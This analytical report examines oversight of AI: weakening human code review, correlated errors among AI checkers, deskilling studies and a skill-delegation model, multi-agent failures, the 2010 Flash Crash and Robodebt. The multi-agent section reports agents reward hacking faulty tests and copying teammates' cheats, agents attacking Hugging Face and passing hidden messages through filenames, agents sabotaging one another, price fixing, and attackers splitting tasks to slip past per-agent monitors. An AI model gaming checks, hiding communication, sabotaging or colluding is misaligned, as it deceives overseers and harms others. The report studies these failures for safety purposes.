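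According to Rabanser and colleagues, coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability because a person reviewed their output before it took effect. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time can be a useful assistant with that review but unacceptable working alone. By April 2026, people no longer reviewed almost a third of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company before they took effect.

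### Letting AI do the checking

AI can review code that people can't, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the AI that wrote the code is likely to share its blind spots. In their model, adding AI review makes the cost of checking the lower of the human cost and a computing cost that shrinks as K grows. Almost everything soon looks affordable to check, which they regard as an illusion because of the shared blind spots. They assume that this problem is large, without estimating it.

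In the team's case, an AI reviewer would have to catch five of the seven faults that now get through to bring the number back to two. Six of those seven are in code that nobody has read, so the result would depend on how well one AI can spot mistakes that a similar AI has just made. The human reviewers might also come to rely on the AI. If they then caught only a quarter of the faults in the code they read, nine faults would be left to the AI reviewer, and it would have to catch seven.

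The evidence so far is mixed. AI tools were reviewing most of the code at He and colleagues' company, and quality didn't visibly collapse. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers found AI review helpful for quality and speed. But in its survey, developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, and some worried about relying on it too much. Developers also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

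AI checking is most promising where a correct answer is easy to recognise. Catalini and colleagues point to mathematical proofs and predicted protein structures, which people can confirm without understanding how the AI found them. They contrast these with thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term effects. Code is more like a proof when a team can state exactly what it must do. A conventional program can then test it or prove it correct, without a language model's blind spots. But somebody still has to write the right specification, and no test will reveal that a team has built the wrong thing. AI will therefore probably take over much of the checking of well-specified code before it can judge a system's overall design.

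A company could test its AI reviewer by having experts read a random sample of the changes it approved, but this takes more work than it seems. Suppose the AI reviewer is useless, so that six of the team's 600 unread changes are still faulty. If experts read 100 of them and catch three-quarters of the faults in that sample, they have about a 45 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, they would have to read more than 300, which is most of the reviewing the team can do in a month.

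## How reliance on AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it

Experts can check a sample of an AI system's work only if they can still do that work themselves. Companies may train fewer juniors once AI takes over routine tasks, and people who already have a skill could lose it. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

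In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations that find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of an endoscopist's performance. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was then on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4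 per cent. That is a drop of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study's main weakness is that the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not they had used AI. Detection on AI days was 25.3 per cent, also below the original 28.4, although that gap could be chance. The data fit two explanations. The workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection on all days, with the tool offsetting part of the drop, or the doctors may have got worse and the tool only partly compensated.

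Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors did only 18 per cent fewer examinations without AI than before, which is hardly enough for an experienced doctor to lose a fifth of their skill in three months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when a detection tool was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the tool to mark the screen may search less thoroughly when it is off.

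Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. None of the differences between the first and last periods was statistically significant.

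Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might be temporary, because they tested doctors after removing the tool, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, a set-up closer to the Polish one, also saw no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 examinations there over three years. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some loss of skill, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that the team included developers of the AI.

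Together, the three studies give little reason to think that experienced endoscopists permanently lose their skill. It is more likely that their attention changes while AI is around. That would still matter for oversight, because that is when doctors are supposed to catch what the AI misses.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they sat an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

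| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 1) | Exam score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

Students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better in practice and 17 per cent worse in the exam, and they didn't notice that they had learned less. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base's reply was correct only about half the time. Wrong answers don't seem to be the main cause of the lower exam scores, because students did about as badly on topics where GPT Base's reasoning was sound. More likely, they copied answers instead of working them out.

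GPT Tutor almost eliminated the harm, but its instructions also contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of more accurate help. The exam came straight after practice, so it gives little evidence of what the students remembered months later. These students also failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

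*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in adults. In the best-controlled experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that was later removed without warning. On the last three problems, those who had had the assistant solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this second gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, and participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so the result probably has more to do with missed practice and a reduced willingness to try than with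 lost skill.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with software developers, whose work is closer to the kind that people will need to oversee. The 52 developers completed a learning task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and they weren't significantly faster at the task. Developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

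AI can also improve learning. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a supervised test without AI, and those who had earlier had access to an assistant scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this experiment along with those described above, and concludes that the evidence can't support a claim that AI improves or erodes skills across whole populations. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what their users can do unaided, and the experiments that measure this have involved about 1,000 people at most.

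### A model of skill and delegation

If reliance does weaken skill, the loss could feed on itself, because people who are worse at a task have more reason to hand it over. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn this idea into two equations. H is human skill, from 0 to 1. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. K is the AI's capability, where 1 matches a human expert. The first equation describes how skill changes:

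change in H = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D.

The first part describes learning, which happens only on tasks people still do themselves (1 − D), builds on what they already know (H) and slows as they approach mastery (1 − H). The learning rate is α, and ε is a small number included so that people can relearn a skill they have lost completely. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at rate β and grows with delegation.

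The second equation describes how delegation changes:

change in D = γ × (K − H) × D × (1 − D) + δ × D × (1 − D) × D̄.

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H), and γ sets how strongly they respond to that gap. They also copy the people around them, whose average level of delegation is D̄, and δ is the strength of that social pressure. The factor D × (1 − D) keeps the delegated share between 0 and 1.

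Suppose the AI's capability is 0.9, people's skill is 0.8 and they delegate 10 per cent of their work. With the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ and δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01), learning adds 0.0073 to skill in one step and forgetting removes 0.0024, so skill rises to 0.805. Delegation rises by 0.45 percentage points because the AI is better and by another 0.45 because of social pressure, reaching 10.9 per cent.

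At this stage nothing looks wrong, because people are getting better at their work and saving time. But delegation keeps growing, and at this level of skill, forgetting overtakes learning once people delegate about a quarter of their tasks. Their skill then starts to fall, which widens the gap between them and the AI, so they delegate more and practise less in a reinforcing feedback loop.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing. In the other, they have no skill and delegate everything. A small disturbance in either state dies out, but a large enough one moves people to the other state. As K approaches 1, smaller disturbances are enough to move people from full skill to none, and at K = 1 the full-skill state is no longer stable.

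Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people following these rules, with some randomness and with the AI unavailable 5 per cent of the time. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8.

| AI capability K | Average skill H at the end |
|---|---|
| Just below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Skill falls most steeply around K = 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. Near this threshold, a slightly better AI can therefore leave people much less skilled.

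### Less practice at taking over

A more reliable AI leaves people less able to take over when it does fail, because they get less practice doing the work themselves. At K = 0.9, average skill ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails, 0.208 if it is unavailable 12 per cent of the time and 0.346 if it is unavailable 25 per cent of the time.

A more reliable AI still leads to far fewer failures on an ordinary day. Suppose people with skill H succeed at a fraction H of the tasks they take over. If the AI is unavailable for 25 per cent of tasks, people fail at about 65 per cent of those, or 16 per cent of all tasks. If it is unavailable for only 5 per cent, they have less skill and fail at 84 per cent of those, but that is only 4 per cent of all tasks. The disadvantage of the more reliable AI appears in a long outage, when people used to frequent failures could do about 35 per cent of the work and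 people used to a perfect AI only 13 per cent.

These failures are also easier to handle than hidden mistakes, because everyone knows the AI has stopped. When a partially safe system gives a wrong answer that looks correct, nobody takes over, so nobody gets practice. Overseers also need to notice mistakes, and the model has no separate term for that ability. Their attention can fade well before their skill does, as it can for drivers who supervise automated cars.

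### How well the model stands up

The threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation, whereas the equations change behaviour only at K = 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which tips some people into dependence early, but how skilled people are and how much they delegate when the AI arrives matter at least as much. In their supplement, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 per cent of their work keep nearly all of their skill at every K below 1. If they start at 0.8 and delegate 10 per cent, as in the simulation, the printed equations with the baseline values lead to full skill at K = 0.7 and to collapse at K = 0.8, even without randomness.

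The simulated figures are hard to check against the equations because they depend on a setting called scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which neither equation includes. The figures are also inconsistent. At K = 0.9 with 5 per cent failures, skill settles near 0.35 in the supplement but at 0.16 in the main text.

Park and colleagues' equation implies a much faster recovery than the centuries they warn a society might need after a decade of delegation. If people stopped using AI altogether, skill would rise from 0 to 0.5 in about 92 steps, compared with the 2,000 given in the supplement. Skill takes about 70 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 under full delegation, so recovery isn't vastly slower than decline. The harder problem is getting people to stop using an AI that is much better than they are.

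The model's fit to real cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Park and colleagues calculated that a forgetting rate of about 0.02 a week would produce the Polish endoscopists' 21 per cent fall over 12 weeks. They did the same for Bastani's students, satellite navigation users and airline pilots. Any curve with one adjustable number can pass through one data point, so these fits don't test the model, as they partly acknowledge. They also describe the Polish doctors as using AI continuously, but the doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it.

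The fit to school results uses far more data, with 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation using three adjustable numbers. But it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and people in a country with more internet users don't necessarily delegate more of their maths to machines. Many other things also changed in those schools over the same period. The fit doesn't include AI capability, so even a perfect match could not show whether a threshold exists.

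Park and colleagues also estimate K for real AI models by dividing their scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 two years later. If the threshold and this measure were both right, skills should have been collapsing for more than three years in any profession that adopted these models widely, but nobody has shown that they have. The decline may be slow or, as Fan would suggest, unmeasured. A simpler explanation is that exam scores are a poor measure of how much of a profession's work people will hand over to AI. That also depends on law, cost and habit, which Park and colleagues' model leaves out.

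D treats all uses of AI alike, which may be the most important omission. The experiments suggest that students learn less when they copy an answer from AI, but not when they ask it for an explanation. People may also spend the time they save on learning something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a second skill and found that it helped only while AI remained weak at that skill.

The model is still useful for showing how a series of sensible decisions could end in dependence. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis, and the evidence so far doesn't support a stronger claim.

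### Practising without AI

The obvious remedy is to require people to do some of the work without AI. In the simulation at K = 0.9, doing 20 per cent of tasks this way raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but people still end with less than half the skill they started with. Raising the requirement to 40 per cent of tasks brings final skill only to 0.528.

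Aviation already has a version of this remedy. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, in suitable conditions. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals similarly schedule periods of work or simulation without AI. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, so that good combined results don't hide a decline in what doctors can do alone.

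The Polish centres show why that measurement matters. Doctors there already worked without AI far more than 20 per cent of the time, but their detection rate still fell. If the cause was a change in how they searched the screen, more days without AI might not have helped unless someone had told them what they were missing.

Practicing without AI on real patients can also put them at risk. In the Norwegian study, the tool made no clear difference to experienced doctors, so they could work without it at little risk to patients. It helped inexperienced doctors a good deal, and they most need to learn to work without it. Simulated cases would let them learn without putting patients at risk.

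Another option is to change how people get help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) compared cheap and expensive AI help with logic puzzles. Between the first and last phases, players' rate of reward rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help, though the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. AI can also act as a coach. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided their attempts. They improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures.

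Either approach takes time now to preserve skills for later. A company whose staff work without AI one day a week will produce less than a rival that doesn't do this, and it may never face an outage that makes the practice worthwhile. Practice without AI is therefore most likely to survive where a regulator can require it of every competitor, or where the people who would suffer from a failure are also the ones paying for the practice.

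## How faults spread and coincide among AI agents

When people stop checking AI output, other AI systems often take over the checking, and the agents producing the output increasingly read and reuse other agents' work. One agent's fault can then spread to the rest. Agents can also make the same mistake without any contact because they are so alike.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and fixed the design and analysis of each one in advance.

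Every agent received a programming problem with several tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish under those rules. Agents could stay honest by reporting the fault, or by handing in correct code and accepting that one test would fail. A cheating agent might write code that recognised that test's input and returned the wrong answer it expected.

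Vaid found that 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

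Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. This comparison alone could exaggerate the influence of teammates, because teammates were working on the same problem and some problems may be more tempting to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied their number.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
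|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example was enough to make most agents cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

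Agents often copied cheats even after they had been rejected. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and 68 per cent still copied it when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

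Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, since they copied identical code much more often when it carried the label. An agent whose correct solutions keep failing can also look in the record and see code that passes. A "rejected" label removes the permission, but agents can still see how the code passes. Deleting rejected code might therefore work better, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

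Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about an accepted one. Vaid recommends accepting code only once it passes hidden tests, so that agents can't tailor their code to the tests.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, so starting a new session removed most of the effect.

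To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 could do either. On the first of two problems, the share that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for agents with none.

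The planted cheater can't explain most of the first wave of cheating. Only its six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the agents free to cheat, could see it, but 11 per cent cheated in that round. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. So watching others fail honestly also seems to start cheating. The spread also depended heavily on the problem. On the second one, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

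Every laboratory task was a programming problem that an agent couldn't pass honestly, which is presumably unusual in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80 per cent of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. The experiments show that cheating can spread very easily under these conditions, but not how often a first cheat occurs in a company's systems or whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread the same way.

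A case at Google DeepMind suggests that the problem can also arise without deliberately faulty tests. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 in just under an hour when one agent discovered an exploit in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant to use it at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

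Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a more serious case, which OpenAI researchers described in August 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face and used filenames in a compromised system as a hidden message board. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson thinks that agents who found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so contact with others may have reinforced their behaviour more than caused it.

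### Checkers with the same blind spot

Agents can fail together even if they never communicate. Suppose three AI checkers examine 10,000 faulty invoices, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, only 10 invoices, or 0.1 per cent, get past all three. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. All 500 invoices in the blind spot get past every checker, which raises the joint failure rate to about 5 per cent, 50 times higher. A fourth checker whose mistakes were also independent would cut the 10 invoices to one, but a fourth checker with the same blind spot would still miss the 500.

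Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. When one model graded another, it marked their shared mistakes as correct, which distorted the results.

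Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too, so the 20 per cent doesn't measure error alone. But an applicant whom the models rank too low has little to gain from applying to more firms.

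How much is a panel of AI judges worth if its members make the same mistakes? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge the relationship between 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as whether one followed from the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8.

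The shared blind spot in the invoice example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, somewhat higher than Kohli measured. Kohli's task may also overstate the problem, because it counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

An obvious remedy is to use a checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models from five families. The chance that two checkers both accept a false claim is

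p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, one method gave an average correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families.

If each checker misses 10 per cent of false claims, that reduction in correlation lowers the share that both miss from 4.2 per cent to 3.3 per cent. Halving one checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.9 per cent. Mixing families helped even less in the actual data. The share that both missed fell from 9.8 per cent to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the models, and rose from 8.4 per cent to 8.9 per cent with another. A buyer should therefore prioritise accuracy over choosing a checker from a different family, even though Kim and colleagues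 found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

An outside check offers more independence than another language model's opinion. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that replacing one of seven AI judges with an outside verification signal made no distinguishable difference to the panel's number of effective votes, but raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points where the panel split four to three. A single vote can't help when the other judges all share the same mistake. In those cases, the outside check would need the power to overrule the panel, much as a failed test can block a change that every reviewer approves.

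### Safety instructions that backfired in another language

Developers often give many agents the same safety instructions, so a weakness in those instructions can affect all the agents at once. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports that one such instruction improved the behaviour of groups of agents in English but worsened it in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire".

Each simulation put ten agents in a fictional residential facility for 15 turns, during which an authority figure subjected them to increasing social and sexual coercion. All the agents ran on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the version, zero, two, five, eight or all ten agents had instructions to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. Fukui ran each version 15 times in each language, for a total of 150 simulations.

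The outcome was a "collective pathology" score, which rose with private thoughts and sexual content and fell with protective statements. In English, the average score fell from +1.27 with no instructed agents to −1.22 with ten. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to +1.00, a smaller change with weaker statistical support. Fukui attributes the difference to the content of the protective statements. About 89 per cent of those in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41 per cent in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or objected to a particular act.

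A larger study tested the same model in 16 languages. At first, the instruction appeared to raise the score in eight languages and lower it in the other eight. With more data, the average rise in the first eight was too small to distinguish from no effect. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, showed no rise in Japanese. The score fell in English for all three models, although Qwen's fall could have been due to chance.

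The score is a problem because it counts keywords and treats private thoughts as a bad sign. Those thoughts alone account for the difference between the two groups of languages. When the scenario turned to forced intimacy, fully instructed groups refused 74 per cent of the time in Japanese and 37 per cent in English. Fukui regards the Japanese refusals as vague and collective, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the instruction made the Japanese groups less safe.

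The instruction was also always in English, and Fukui acknowledges that agents writing in Japanese may have handled it differently because it was in a foreign language. The study is a good reason to test safety instructions in every language people will use them in, but it is weak evidence that such instructions do harm.

### The crash of May 2010

Similar behaviour can do more damage when agents compete for something limited. Repeating a request is a sensible response to a busy system, but it fails when every agent does it at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only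 117 jobs.

The US stock market had a much costlier version of this problem on 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analysed records of individual trades from that day. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures tied to the S&P 500 index of US shares. The program was designed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

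The rule was based on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from fast trading programs passing contracts among themselves. The official investigation, reported in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, found that at one stage they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, so the 9 per cent rule required nearly eight times as many sales. Those sales set off more trading, creating reinforcing feedback.

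By 2:45:28, the contract had fallen 5.1 per cent and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. This gave buyers time to return before anyone could push the price down further. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the safeguard is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough.

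When trading resumed, prices stabilised, and the contract rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. CME Group credits the pause with this recovery. It has an interest in doing so, but there is good evidence for the claim. FOW reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose, so the recovery must have come from a change in how everyone else responded.

The pause covered only one market. Prices of individual shares and funds kept falling, and investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. Most prices had recovered by 3:08. The SEC, which regulates the US stock market, then worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fast traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it, and they recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

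A pause could help with AI agents if somebody could impose it on all of them at once. An exchange can pause all trading in a contract because it handles every order, and it can see trouble in the price within seconds. A company whose agents share a code repository could similarly stop accepting new work while someone investigated. But agents at different companies may have no common platform where anyone could impose a pause. A pause also helps only if something changes during it. Buyers returned to the market during the 2010 pause, but Vaid's agents would probably have kept cheating after one unless somebody had cleaned up the record.

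### What group tests can find

Developers still test mostly one agent at a time. Anderson found hardly any tests of groups in the system cards that accompany new models, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena. Testing gpt-5.6-luna agents alone would have shown that 7 per cent cheated, but not that 94 per cent did after seeing a cheat accepted.

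A group of agents can also make a worse decision than a single agent would with the same information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent.

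Other tests reveal conflicts that no user intended. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, agents sabotaged each other's work, for example by disabling accounts or disguising malicious code as another agent's. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Each agent's instructions were harmless on their own, so testing each agent alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

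Agents can also cooperate too well. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers, they began fixing prices almost immediately if they could talk privately. Even when they couldn't communicate directly, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

People can deliberately exploit the gap between individual and group behaviour. Anderson describes a hacking group that divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to different Claude agents. A monitor that looked at each agent separately could miss the attack, so a realistic test would need to check whether anyone could recognise the combined task.

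Group tests have limits. Anthropic mostly tested groups of copies of one model in nearly identical situations, and it expects agents in real use to vary more. There are also too many possible groups to test them all, since just ten models can form 120 trios. A company has more control over what its own agents share, such as the record of past work, the job queue and the rule for accepting a submission. It could plant a fault in one agent's work, count how many others repeat it, and then run the test again with a different acceptance rule.

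## A government office that relied on faulty automation: Robodebt

An institution can keep using a faulty system even when people inside it have found the fault and could switch the system off. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to demand repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, including some who owed nothing. Robodebt ran on simple rules, not modern AI, and its central fault was a division sum, so it offers no evidence about how AI models fail. But it is a well-documented case of how ministers, officials and watchdogs can behave once a government is counting on an automated system's results.

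The main source is the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The commission concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

### Dividing a year's income by 26

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help in those weeks. The tax office knew only what employers had paid each worker over a longer period, often a year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared these totals with the income recipients had declared.

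If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit in any fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment by DHS and raised a debt. This account comes from the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

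Suppose a student gets A$500 a fortnight and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) The student earns nothing for 16 fortnights and correctly declares this, then leaves benefits and earns A$2,600 a fortnight for the remaining ten fortnights of the year. The student's income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 16 fortnights on benefits | 10 fortnights in work |
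|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$2,600 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$50 | Not claimed |

The system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 16 fortnights, a total of A$7,200. The 10 per cent penalty that DHS usually added would bring the debt to A$7,920, although the student actually owed nothing.

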